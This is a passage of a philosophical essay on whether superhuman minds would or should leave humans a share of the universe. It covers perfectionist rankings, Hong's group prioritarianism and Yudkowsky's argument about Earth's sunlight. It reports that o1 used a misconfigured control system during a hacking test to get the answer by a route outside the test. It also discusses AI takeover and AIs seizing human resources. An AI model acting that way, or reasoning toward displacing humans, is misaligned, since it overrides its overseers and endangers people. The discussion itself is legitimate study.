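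### If excellence reaches a ceiling

If H stops rising at some level of resources, everything beyond that level is free for other uses. If it stopped at a million galaxies, for example, 99.995% of the 20 billion within reach would be surplus. When two futures have the same H, only L can make one better than the other, so anyone who accepts the two-level ranking must think it better to fill the surplus with good lives than to leave it empty, which gives the monster its own reason to help humans.

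On simple maximax, by contrast, giving the surplus to humans and letting it go to waste would be equally acceptable. Humans would be much better off living alongside a perfectionist who gives ordinary lives even a little value than one who gives them none.

But L contains more than human lives. If pleasure matters most within L, then hedonium or super-beneficiaries could make better use of the surplus than we could, and humans would face the utility monster instead of the perfectionist monster. Their position would be somewhat better, because giving them a small share can again be a small loss, unless some good within L also has lexical priority.

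The value of excellence may have a ceiling. Huddleston doubts that Nietzsche saw cultural excellence as a quantity to maximize, and finds it far from obvious that five hundred more great composers would make the world five hundred times better. Hurka's model could have a ceiling too. He suggests that ten pulls on the same lever should count for less than ten different actions, and one way to do this is to count only the different *kinds* of subordinate goal. If the number of kinds is limited, the score eventually stops rising. A perfectionist could answer that a mind with more resources will always find another kind, but there would be a surplus unless this stayed true until the minds had used the last reachable star.

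A surplus in the distant future might not protect people in the early centuries, when artificial minds would have only a few stars and each star might raise H. If H measures the level those minds eventually reach, they can leave the solar system alone and expand elsewhere, as long as the delay does not lower that level. But if H adds up over time, so that a hundred years of superhuman art are better than ninety-nine, every early delay is a permanent loss.

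### If only the highest peak counts

H might depend only on the highest peak that anyone ever reaches. Once somebody had written the greatest possible symphony, nothing later could lower that peak, so all remaining resources would be free, as they are above a ceiling. Superhuman minds would then lose their special claim, since they would have nothing higher left to achieve.

An achievement is certain to remain the greatest only if no available use of resources could produce a greater one. If the resources of one more star would always make a greater symphony possible, then pursuing the greatest single achievement rules out leaving any resources for humans, just as maximizing the total value of all masterpieces does.

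Physics makes this less likely. Galaxies too far apart to exchange results cannot work on one symphony together, so most of them could contribute only by making separate attempts. Suppose 20 billion galaxies each make one attempt, with equal prospects. Each then has a one-in-20-billion chance of producing the best. Leaving the Milky Way to humans would have that chance of lowering the highest peak, and would otherwise sacrifice nothing. Most people would think this settled the matter in favour of humans, but someone who accepts the two-level ranking still has to worry about that tiny chance.

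Nietzsche seems to judge single lives differently. He tells people to die at the right time, and not to be like apples that stay on the branch long after they taste best. Hurka notes that this suggests averaging over moments, so that mediocre years make a life worse, as a long decline can spoil a sporting career, though he thinks it would be an exaggeration to attribute the principle to Nietzsche on the basis of a few remarks. If H were an average over everyone in a civilization, it would be worse for humans than any version so far, because they would lower H simply by existing, even if they used nothing that anyone else wanted. But it is hard to see why a happy village that takes nothing from the geniuses should make the universe worse.

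### A chance of one in a trillion

Artificial minds might be almost certain that one more star would add nothing to H, but still think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that it would. Taking the Sun for that chance would kill humans, who would otherwise have a long future. If the minds compare expected H before anything else, they will rank taking the Sun above leaving it, without considering human lives.

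*Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* describes a similar choice about surgery. The operation will lead either to a long and happy life or to death. Most people would agree to it only if the odds of success were good enough, but someone who valued the long and happy life overwhelmingly would agree at any odds above zero. This violates one of the postulates that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to define rational choice, but the paper maintains that such a patient is not outright irrational. It cites a very similar argument from Pascal, who thought any chance of eternal bliss was worth a life of belief. So the strict perfectionist's view can't be dismissed as simply irrational.

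Perfectionists could stop comparing expected amounts. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) objects that maximizing expected value leads to "Pascalian fanaticism" about minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs, and defends a theory that relies on stochastic dominance instead. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one. On the two-level ranking, the best outcome here is a higher H without humans, followed by the present H with humans, then the present H without them. Neither option dominates, because taking the Sun gives a better chance of the best outcome while leaving it gives a better chance of avoiding the worst. By this test alone, a perfectionist may therefore spare the humans without giving up the ranking.

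However, dominance only permits sparing humans and doesn't require it. It also seems too permissive in other cases. According to *Exceeding Expectations*, a complete theory should tell us to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten, but dominance applied to those two options alone doesn't settle the choice.

Uncertainty can also work in humans' favour. They might one day think of something that no artificial mind would have thought of, or rebuild civilization if those minds failed. Trying to remove them might start a war, and the chance that it would damage H is surely more than one in a trillion. So in practice a strict perfectionist might leave humans alone for a long time. But humans' survival would depend on which of two very small probabilities was larger, and the minds that wanted the humans' star would make that estimate.

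(People who merely suspect that the ranking is correct face a similar problem if they weigh each moral theory's stakes by their confidence in it. Suppose we have 99% confidence in a theory that scores sparing humans at +10 and 1% in one that scores it at −10³⁰. The average is disastrous. The median is still +10, and *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) finds that choosing by the median avoids the problem completely.)

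### Treating tiny losses as ties

A simple repair is to ignore very small losses of H. If differences of up to one ten-thousandth count as ties, L breaks the tie in favour of giving humans a 0.01% share.

But other groups could make the same request, such as a second human colony or a society of digital minds with modest talents. Ten thousand groups that each took one ten-thousandth would take everything. At each step H would count as tied and L would rise, so each step would be an improvement. But together the steps would lead from the greatest civilization possible to one with no superhuman excellence at all, which the perfectionist considers a catastrophe. No consistent ranking can treat every step as an improvement and the whole series as a catastrophe. Ignoring very small probabilities causes the same problem. If a trillion stars each have an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of raising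 H, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will raise it.

A fixed limit would work better. All lower goods together could reduce H by at most one ten-thousandth of its best attainable value. If ten thousand groups divided this share equally, each would get one part in a hundred million, which is still 200 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. The limit has to be calculated from the original total, though. If each new group could take a ten-thousandth of whatever remained, ten thousand groups would together take about 63% of everything.

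A strict perfectionist can reply that a budget abandons the theory. Humans may prevent two million galaxies' worth of masterpieces, but once they reach that limit, they may not prevent even one more poem. And if human lives justify giving up one ten-thousandth of H, why not two ten-thousandths? The budget might be a sensible political settlement, but its defenders need a reason for it from outside the ranking.

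### A very large finite weight

Perfectionists could instead give excellence an enormous but finite weight. Suppose that losing all superhuman excellence would be w times as bad as losing human flourishing, and that superhuman excellence is proportional to resources. Reserving a share s of resources for humans then gives up excellence worth w × s and saves human flourishing worth 1. Sparing humans is better if w × s is less than 1, which means that w must be smaller than 1/s, the ratio of all resources to the human share.

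The table shows the loss from giving humans each of several shares at three weights, assuming they would live equally well on any of them. Humans should have the share wherever the loss is below 1.

| Human share | w = 1 million | w = 1 trillion | w = 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of everything | 100 | 100 million | 10²¹ |
| The Milky Way | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| One solar system | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 100,000 |
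| Humanity's present energy use | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 3 × 10⁻²² | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

At a weight of a million, humans can have the Milky Way but not the two million galaxies of Shulman and Bostrom's split. At a trillion, they can have a solar system but not a galaxy. At 10²⁵, even a solar system is too much, and they would have to live on an amount of energy closer to what they use now. On a single crowded planet where humans needed half of everything, any weight above 2 would justify displacing them.

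This works only because the weight applies to the whole of H. A perfectionist might instead think that each star's worth of superhuman excellence matters ten times as much as human flourishing. Reserving one star for humans then loses 10 units of value and saves 1, whether the universe has a hundred stars or 10²², because only the absolute loss counts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a finite multiplier more plausible than absolute priority, but notes a drawback. Many perfectionists want to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that any population of people with excellent lives is worse than some larger population whose lives are barely worth living. With a finite weight of a trillion, drab lives could outweigh all the art and science in the universe if their total value exceeded a trillion times that of human flourishing. A strict perfectionist will say that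 lexical priority was meant to prevent this.

Capping the total value of L, as in the earlier example where the limit was 100, avoids the Repugnant Conclusion without lexical priority. No number of drab lives can then outweigh a great enough H, and it can still be right to give up a little excellence for flourishing humans. But other lower goods might bring L so close to its limit that humans could add almost nothing to it.

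### Rules against killing

A moral rule could forbid killing humans even if killing them led to a better outcome. Followers of Kant think it is wrong to take one person's organs to save several others, because each person has a dignity that good results cannot override. Such a rule would protect ten billion people from a mind that wanted their star, while leaving that mind free to pursue H in any way that didn't kill them.

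Nietzsche would not have accepted the rule. Hurka finds none of these prohibitions in Nietzsche's work. When Nietzsche discusses promises, he focuses on the strength of will that promising requires and ignores any duty to keep a promise at the expense of good results. On Huddleston's reading, most people gain their dignity by serving as a means to culture, so their dignity can hardly be a reason not to use them.

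Other perfectionists might ask why excellence should outrank every other good but still give way to a rule. One answer is that ranking outcomes doesn't settle what anyone ought to do. Robertson points out that a great achievement can be good even though someone incapable of it has no reason to attempt it. His example concerns inability, but a duty not to kill could be another reason why what we ought to do differs from what is best.

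The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers permitting people to favour their own perfection over other people's, to a reasonable degree. Humans could use that to refuse to give up their star, but the monster could use it too. The encyclopedia warns that this permission would seem to let people harm others for the sake of their own perfection, so a prohibition on such harm would protect humans better.

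The rule would still have to allow some risk. Almost any large project could kill somebody, so if the rule forbade any risk of death, a tiny risk to a single human could halt the engineering of a whole galaxy. That would be the one-in-a-trillion problem in reverse. A rule against killing also gives no reason to object if humans choose to die out, as Shiller proposed.

People drawn to lexical rankings could put a harm at the top. Simon Knutsson describes a weak form of this idea, on which a large enough amount of one bad, such as all the horrors in the world's war zones and torture chambers, is worse than any amount of another. He notes that similar rankings can hold between bads and goods. Killing ten billion people against their will seems at least as good a candidate for the top level as the last increment of superhuman art.

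### Excellences that differ by small steps

The small-steps argument challenges lexical superiority itself. Suppose a superhuman proof has a depth of a million and a human one a depth of 1. A series of possible proofs, each 1% less deep than the one before, connects them in about 1,375 steps. It is hard to believe that at any step one proof outranks any number of proofs that are only 1% less deep.

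Suppose that ten proofs at each level are always at least as good as one at the level above. A hundred are then at least as good as one two levels up, and a thousand as one three levels up. By the end of the chain, 10¹³⁷⁵ human proofs are at least as good as the superhuman one, so the superhuman proof is not lexically superior. This reasoning relies on what Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call Independence, the principle that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good always produces a whole at least as good. They prove that, given Independence, one end of a chain can be strictly superior to the other only if the chain has an abrupt break somewhere.

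A perfectionist could reply that 10¹³⁷⁵ human proofs would never fit into a universe with at most 10²³ reachable stars, so superhuman proofs would outweigh human ones in practice. But the number of human proofs needed depends heavily on the exchange rate. If 102 proofs at each level are enough to match 100 at the level above, about 670 billion human proofs would be enough, and ten billion people could produce those by writing 67 each.

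A better reply is to reject Independence. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three types of object, where the first object of each type is worth 5, 3 and 2 respectively, and each further object of the same type adds half as much as the one before. Any number of the worst type is worth less than 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, so a single object of the best type is worth more. But three of the middle type are worth 5.25, more than one of the best, and three of the worst type are worth 3.5, more than one of the middle. The best type is therefore strictly superior to the worst, but not to the middle, and the middle is not strictly superior to the worst. Their earlier paper, *Millian Superiorities*, has the same result, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses it to argue that the small-steps argument is not valid against lexical views in general.

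This preserves a kind of lexical superiority, but it doesn't rescue the case for the monster. In the example, each extra object of the best type also adds less value than the one before. Five of the best objects are worth about 9.69, and a sixth adds only 0.16. The first object of the worst type would add 2, provided its value doesn't depend on the better objects already there. A universe with five superhuman masterpieces and one human work is then better than a universe with six superhuman masterpieces, even though one superhuman masterpiece outranks any number of human works.

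The millionth masterpiece can take priority over every human life only if there is an abrupt break at the line between H and L. Some perfectionists may accept one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that someone with a perfectionist list of goods might see no problem with small worsenings leading to a strictly inferior outcome. But designers could make minds of every grade between ours and the highest. Somebody would then have to say exactly where the line falls, and minds just below it could lose everything to minds whose proofs were 1% deeper.

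### When a smaller share helps

Making the human share smaller can disarm the monster in two ways. First, the share may become small enough to fit within resources that would add nothing to H, because H has reached its ceiling or its peak, or because too little remains for another masterpiece. The monster must also be sure of this, or choose in a way that doesn't let a negligible chance decide. Second, if H as a whole has a finite weight, the share may become small enough that w × s falls below 1.

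If every star raises H and H has strict priority, the monster would not leave humans any share of the stars, however small, even in a universe a trillion times larger. To get a share, humans would need a rule that takes priority over H, or a way to raise H that the monster could not achieve without them.

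## Hong's argument for counting groups as well as individuals

A total utilitarian might leave humans a share of the universe as a bargain or a hedge, but would still think that the best future had no humans in it. In *Group prioritarianism* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Hong proposes a theory of value on which the best future can contain both humans and super-beneficiaries. Baum and Owe also suggested that coexistence might be best in itself, because Earth and empty planets may be most valuable when put to different uses. Hong instead changes how the well-being of different kinds of beings adds up.

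Hong assumes, as Nozick did, that sacrificing humanity to the monster would be wrong. Rights, or values other than well-being, could explain why, and Hong thinks such explanations may well be correct. But he wants an argument that would also persuade people who value only well-being and judge acts only by their consequences. Those people could endanger humanity if they decided they were obliged to replace it.

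### Why most theories favour replacement

Suppose the resources that sustain one happy human could sustain ten artificial minds, each with a hundred times as much well-being as the human. The same resources would then produce a thousand times as much well-being if they went to artificial minds. Hong assumes for the sake of argument that machines can have well-being, since human survival is easier to justify if they can't.

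Hong wants to resist a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, which holds that replacing one happy human with ten of these artificial minds always makes a population better. If the principle were true and we replaced a hundred humans one at a time, every step would be an improvement, so the best population in the series would be the last one, with a thousand artificial minds and no humans.

Each replacement raises both total and average well-being, so it is an improvement under theories that maximize either. It is also an improvement under prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for the worse off. On this view, each further gain to the same individual counts for less, but ten very happy minds still count for more than one happy human, even if well-being above the best human level counts for nothing.

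The version of prioritarianism that Stroppa defends in *The Monstrous Conclusion* has the same difficulty. On this view, the moral importance of one individual's welfare approaches a limit without reaching it. This prevents a single monster from outweighing a large population, but a large population of monsters could still outweigh us.

Some person-affecting views block the argument. If one outcome can be better than another only when it is better for somebody, creating ten happy minds in place of a human is no improvement. But Hong thinks these views leave too many pairs of populations incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. They also don't imply that a world of artificial minds alone would be worse than a mixed one.

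### Adding up within groups and between them

Hong applies the prioritarian idea to groups. His formula for the overall goodness of a population X is

O(X) = g(wₛ(xₛ)) + g(wₕ(xₕ)).

Here xₛ and xₕ are the percentages of resources that go to super-beneficiaries and to humans. The functions wₛ and wₕ turn those resources into each group's combined well-being. For simplicity, Hong takes this to be the sum of the members' well-being. The function g turns a group's well-being into a contribution to the overall good. Because g is concave, the more well-being a group already has, the less each further unit contributes.

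He supports this with three examples unrelated to AI. In the first, two equally well-off and equally qualified people apply for a job, and one belongs to a historically marginalized group. In the second, a nature reserve would give a hundred polar bears five units of well-being each per year, while building a mall on their habitat would give a thousand people one unit each. In the third, two groups are now equally well off, but one oppressed the other in the past. Many people would favour hiring the marginalized applicant, choosing the reserve and making some reparations, although none of these choices produces more total well-being than the alternative.

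Hong's theory explains all three judgments the same way, but the explanation seems to fit some better than others. The case for reparations seems to depend on one group having wronged the other. If the gap had arisen from good and bad harvests, fewer people would think anything was owed once it had closed. Super-beneficiaries might be much better off than humans without having wronged anyone.

### A worked example

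Suppose there are 100 units of resources. Humans get one unit of well-being from each, and artificial minds get 1,000. Let g be the square root function, Hong's first choice.

| Policy | Well-being of artificial minds | Well-being of humans | Simple total | Hong's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10.00 |
| Half to each | 50,000 | 50 | 50,050 | 230.68 |
| 1% to humans | 99,000 | 1 | 99,001 | 315.64 |
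| 0.1% to humans | 99,900 | 0.1 | 99,900.1 | 316.39 |
| Everything to artificial minds | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 316.23 |

The last policy has the highest simple total, but the policy with the highest total on Hong's measure gives humans about 0.1% of the resources. Moving that first tenth of a unit of resources to humans lowers the artificial minds' well-being by 100 units and their contribution to Hong's total by 0.16. Humans gain only a tenth of a unit of well-being, but this raises their contribution from zero to 0.32.

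Coexistence is better by only about 0.05%. If keeping humans around reduced the artificial minds' well-being by a further 0.1%, perhaps through the effort of guarding a boundary, that advantage would disappear. Giving humans too large a share is also worse than giving them nothing, and in this example the threshold is about 0.4%.

Hong finds it striking that the best human share would be 0.01%, the same figure as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, if artificial minds were 10,000 times as efficient as humans. With a square root, the best share is always 1 / (k + 1), where k is the efficiency ratio, so a ratio of 10,000 gives about 0.01%. The match provides little independent support for either proposal, because the theory requires neither a square root nor that ratio.

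Other concave functions give very different shares.

| Choice of g | Best human share if k = 1,000 | Best human share if k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being to the power 0.9 | 1 part in 10²⁷ | 1 part in 10³⁶ |
| Square root | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Cube root | 3% | 1% |
| Natural logarithm | 50% | 50% |

The logarithm favors humans the most, but it falls without limit as well-being approaches zero. Losing any recognized group would then be infinitely bad, which brings back the kind of absolute priority that makes the perfectionist monster so hard to bargain with.

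### When coexistence comes out best

Concavity alone is not enough to protect humans. Suppose an extra unit of well-being is worth half as much to a group that already has 100,000 units as to a group that has none. A unit of resources then produces at least 500 units of good among artificial minds and at most one among humans, so the artificial minds should get all the resources. Hong therefore says only that Beneficent Replacement fails if g is "concave enough".

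Coexistence is also best only once both groups exist. Hong adopts the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, on which populations containing different groups are incomparable. He needs it because his formula would otherwise count creating divisions as an improvement. Suppose a group with 1,000 units of well-being oppresses its bald members until they count as a separate group. If the two groups then have 500 and 490 units, the sum of their square roots is 44.5, while the square root of 1,000 is 31.6, so by the formula oppression would have improved the world.

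The principle prevents this result, but Hong admits it also has the unpleasant implication that oppression does not make the world worse if it creates a new group. A weaker principle could treat the effect on groups as one consideration among several, but then the extra well-being of the artificial minds might still justify replacing us.

According to Hong, we can choose between a world with only humans, a world where humans and super-beneficiaries live together, and a world where super-beneficiaries replace humans. The human group exists in all three, since it exists already. The first world is incomparable with the other two, but the second can be better than the third. So the theory gives no reason to create super-beneficiaries, though it can give a reason to keep humans if somebody does.

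The size of the available universe also matters. With a square root, the best human share is the same proportion of any total. In the reachable universe, 0.1% would be about 20 million galaxies, but on Earth, if everything we now use sustains eight billion people, 0.1% would sustain only eight million. On a crowded planet, the theory would therefore protect humanity from extinction but favour displacing nearly every human, an outcome close to Shiller's token number of people in small communities.

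History could reduce the share further. Parfit objected that the average view makes the case for having children depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since new lives might lower the average. Hong's theory faces a milder version of this objection. If Egyptians once had a golden age, giving a chocolate bar to an Egyptian today may do less good than giving it to an equally happy non-Egyptian. Hong regards this sensitivity to the past as an advantage, because the case for reparations depends on it.

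But if past well-being counts, the well-being humans have already had counts too. In the worked example, the best future share for humans falls to zero once their past well-being reaches 0.1 units, a thousandth of what they could get from all the remaining resources. If those resources are one planet's over the next thousand years, that is a single year's worth, which humanity has surely had already. But human history is far too short to matter against billions of galaxies lasting billions of years. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows more generally that many theories that don't simply add up well-being start to agree with one that does when there is a large enough population our choices cannot affect. Hong does not draw this conclusion about the human past, which his example leaves out.

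### How to draw the groups

If each individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if all minds form one group, it becomes something like total utilitarianism. Both views imply that humans should be replaced, so the argument works only if there are groups larger than one individual but smaller than the set of all minds.

Hong suggests deciding which groups count by looking for features that help explain vast differences in well-being. The ability to experience superhuman well-being is such a feature, unlike having a surname that begins with K. But he doesn't require a group to differ in well-being. Cantonese speakers in China may deserve their own schools and news channels even if they are as well off as everyone else, and humans could likewise count as a separate minority among artificial minds no happier than we are.

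Hong argues that we must judge a proposed group partly by asking whether it would be better to direct resources to it. This counts against treating the people exactly as happy as Bob as a group, because directing resources to them obviously wouldn't be better. He compares this approach to David Lewis's theory of statements about what would have happened, which relies on how similar possible worlds are. We can't measure that similarity without consulting our judgments about the statements themselves, yet we still learn something about their logic from the theory. Hong was franker in an earlier draft, *Group Prioritarianism* (FSH, 2023), where he doubted that a good general theory of groups was possible.

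This method makes the argument less useful against someone who already favours replacement. Such a person doesn't think humans should get resources for being human, and so has no reason to recognize them as a group that counts. Uploaded humans are hard to classify on any view. They have human memories, but if they can enjoy superhuman well-being, Hong's first test seems to group them with the artificial minds.

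### Many small groups

If each human were replaced by ten artificial minds that formed a new group, concavity would no longer protect us, because every new group would start from zero. Under the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, such replacements would make the world neither better nor worse. Hong adds that we can't really do this, since we would have to treat each group completely differently in social terms.

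Designers might find it easier than Hong thinks to create artificial minds that count as separate groups. A separate language and culture seem to be enough in his Cantonese example, and engineers could give artificial minds far stranger differences. Suppose there were 1,000 kinds of artificial mind, each 1,000 times as efficient as humans. With a square root, the best human share would drop to about a millionth, from about a thousandth with only one kind. If there were one kind of artificial mind and humans counted as 1,000 separate peoples, the human share would rise to half.

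The group-affecting principle gives humans limited protection. Under it, creating another kind of mind is not an improvement, but once that kind exists, moving resources to it from humans can be. A civilization could therefore shrink the human share step by step without ever making the world worse by the theory's standards.

### Whether the theory favours humans

The formula doesn't mention humans. It would protect polar bears or a dwindling line of obsolete robots on the same terms, if they counted as a group and could have well-being. At first it might even favour super-beneficiaries. If ten billion humans had one unit of well-being each and a single artificial mind had 100, the humans would have far more as a group. With a square root, a further unit of well-being would then count 10,000 times as much if it went to the machine rather than to the humans.

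Hong acknowledges a similar problem in a case he calls Neglect the Masses, in which a few extremely rich royals live beside an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Because the masses have more total well-being than the royals, the theory can favour adding one mediocre royal life over doubling the well-being of every poor person. This result is embarrassing for a view that began with concern for disadvantaged groups.

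One possible repair is to change how well-being adds up *within* each group. Hong considers Hurka's variable value view, on which extra members add a lot to a small population, while in a large one the average matters more. But that view has its own problems, and Hong also considers accepting the result. He points out that humans are the privileged few compared with insects, so a rule that always favoured the masses might give all our resources to insects. A rule that always favoured the few would give everything to super-beneficiaries. Hong regards his theory as a reasonable middle ground, though a non-human reader might question why humans' position should define the middle.

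### Variety without fixed groups

Hong's paper seems to have drawn no published reply so far. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill based on joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, presents a newer theory that uses a similar idea without having to draw sharp lines around groups. It starts from the thought that a world of many different excellent lives is better than the same number of copies of the best one. Hong's theory values variety only between groups, so it allows the 99.9% that went to artificial minds to go entirely to identical copies.

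On the saturation view, every possible kind of experience has a place on a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds value to its own area and a little to the surrounding area, but it adds less where there is already more value. In a toy version with nine areas, each worth at most 1, endless copies of one kind of life can never be worth more than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

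This gives a reason to have several kinds of mind, and it applies to artificial minds as much as to ours. In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill writes that a future of diverse human-inspired lives, with no AI or alien-like forms of life, might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. Hong's theory gives no such reason to create AI or alien-like life.

MacAskill also discusses the philosopher Elliott Thornley's objection that moving from the uniform world to the varied one makes some lives worse and none better, so no one benefits from the variety. MacAskill answers that anyone who values art or knowledge for its own sake already accepts that a world can be better without being better for anyone. Hong's theory avoids the objection as long as the groups stay the same, because making someone worse off without benefiting anyone always lowers a group's total.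 Another critic, in *The Reified Referent*, suggests that variety could be useful for exploration, which might explain its appeal even if it has no value in itself.

The saturation view may protect human experiences better than it protects humans. If an artificial mind could enjoy falling in love or riding a bicycle much as we do, while using less energy, it could supply the human kinds of experience without us.

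### From well-being to excellence

Hong doesn't say what well-being consists of, and he allows that it may be a list of objective goods. A perfectionist who thinks that knowledge and achievement make a life go better can therefore use his formula as it stands. Someone who values great works apart from the lives of their makers would have to change the formula to count each group's excellence instead of its well-being. Hong does not make this change, and only part of his reasoning supports it.

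His appeal to fairness doesn't carry over to excellence, because a neglected theorem, unlike a person, can't be owed reparations. His appeal to diversity carries over better. Forethought's draft observes that the first carving of Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and that reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. If human art is a distinct kind of excellence, the first human masterpiece might add more to the universe than another superhuman one.

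But human excellence may not differ from machine excellence in the relevant way. A person who proves a theorem that machines have already proved still achieves something, but adds no new theorem. If artificial composers could write in every human style, a perfectionist who cared only about the works could have the whole variety of human music without any humans.

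## Yudkowsky's case: would a superintelligence leave Earth its sunlight?

Hong's theory gives anyone who cares about what is best a reason to keep humans in the future. But a powerful AI might not care about what is best, so the theory leaves open whether humans and superhuman minds *would* coexist.

Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, often say that superintelligent machines would leave us alone because the solar system is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would give up very little by sparing us, but he thinks an AI with no interest in us would not give up even that.

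### The price of Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky imagines machines building a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors that surrounds the Sun and captures its light. The shell would give off the used energy as infrared, which plants cannot live on. The machines would have to leave a gap in the shell to keep life on Earth going.

The size of the gap follows from Earth's radius r and its distance d from the Sun. By the time sunlight gets here, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², and Earth catches as much of it as a flat disc of area πr² would. The fraction is therefore

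πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)².

Earth's radius r is 6,378 km and its distance d from the Sun is 149.6 million km, so the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, (r / 2d)², is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

The luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and $77.18 is the same fraction of that fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't leave a gap for Earth's sunlight just because it had the rest of the Sun's output, any more than Arnault would send you $77 just because he is rich.

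Suppose the AI could get value c from the light and places value v on humans being alive. It will leave the gap only if v is greater than c. A larger solar system makes c a smaller share of what the AI has, but if v is zero, the AI won't give up any c above zero. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, Yudkowsky writes, but almost everything depends on whether he wants to. Random generosity wouldn't help much either. If Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another until he ran out of money, he would pay for about 2.2 billion things, far fewer than the number of possible things.

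If an AI did want us alive, it would hardly need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of them need 800 billion watts, or one part in 220,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. As a share of the Sun's whole output, this would cost Arnault about a thirtieth of a cent. (Growing our food takes much more light than that, because plants waste most of what they receive.)

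### Paying for the light

Humans might offer to buy their sunlight. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, each country has the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

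The law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the possibility of taking what the other side lives on. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, but if Sylvania's farmland would save it two, Freedonia does better by seizing the land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work did not always cover the cost of their hay, and some were slaughtered for glue. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a 2024 follow-up, discusses what the law does and doesn't imply about them. Humans would be in the same position if an AI could gain more by using Earth's sunlight itself than by leaving it to us and trading with us.

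Seizing land also takes resources. A discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* mentions the view that AIs would compromise with humans because war is usually wasteful, as many social scientists believe. But only large losses would deter a patient AI. The Sun has about five billion years left, and in that time Earth will receive about as much sunlight as the Sun emits in 2.3 years. If a war used up less energy than this, the AI would eventually gain more than it lost.

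Humans would have the most bargaining power before the AI built any shell, while it still depended on power stations and factories that people could wreck. They would also need a way to enforce the deal once the AI no longer depended on those facilities, as they would with Shulman and Bostrom's split.

### Why an AI might want all of it

An AI that needed only a few gigawatts would have no reason to surround the Sun. Yudkowsky replies that developers would not be content with such an AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

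Companies want systems that persist at hard problems, and Yudkowsky thinks training for this produces minds that try hard at everything. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024. During a test of its hacking skills, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer.

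This is evidence of persistence at a task, not of an unlimited appetite for energy. A chess engine contests every pawn without trying to get a bigger computer. Yudkowsky also has a more technical argument for such an appetite. If an AI has a hundred goals and just one of them always benefits slightly from more energy, the AI will want all of the Sun's energy. An AI with modest goals might build an ambitious AI to serve it, since that could take the least effort. If there were many superintelligences, a single greedy one could take our sunlight unless the others stopped it.

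### A very small amount of concern

Arnault is an awkward example because he does give to charity, as commenters on Yudkowsky's post pointed out. One put the total at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Another thought that asking to keep sunlight we already have is more sympathetic than asking for cash. These points suggest that a mind with many goals might have a few generous ones, but they don't refute Yudkowsky, who was describing how anyone treats a goal they don't share.

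One commenter imagined a future GPT-100 replying that if it gave humans an Earth, all the GPT-99s would want one, and then the GPT-98s. But an AI could leave an Earth's worth of sunlight to each of a thousand predecessors and lose less than one two-millionth of the Sun's light.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that AIs are likely to have a little kindness toward humans. Humans care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, and he thinks we would collectively devote well over a millionth of our resources to it. Kindness this slight takes so few resources that evolution exerted almost no pressure to remove it, and the same may be true of training. AIs also learn by imitating people, and developers reward them for seeming kind. So Christiano finds it strange to be confident that AIs will have a million times less kindness than the one intelligent species we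 have observed. He still puts the probability that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

How much a slightly kind AI would preserve depends on how much it has. A millionth of the Sun's light is more than two thousand times what Earth receives. A trillionth is only a 450th of what Earth receives, too little to keep the forests and oceans alive. But it is 400 trillion watts, 500 times the power all human bodies use, and would feed everyone even if crops grown under lamps turned only 1% of it into food. An AI that had one star and was willing to give us a trillionth of its light might therefore let the biosphere die and keep people in shelters.

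Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares respond to the argument from slight kindness in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would develop even a slight preference for kindness. Even if one of its billion preferences were that free people get what they want, they argue, its other preferences would probably distort that one, just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive.

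The AI could also interpret the preference in many ways. It might grant everybody's wishes until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold us to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals are people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect reality would be stranger.

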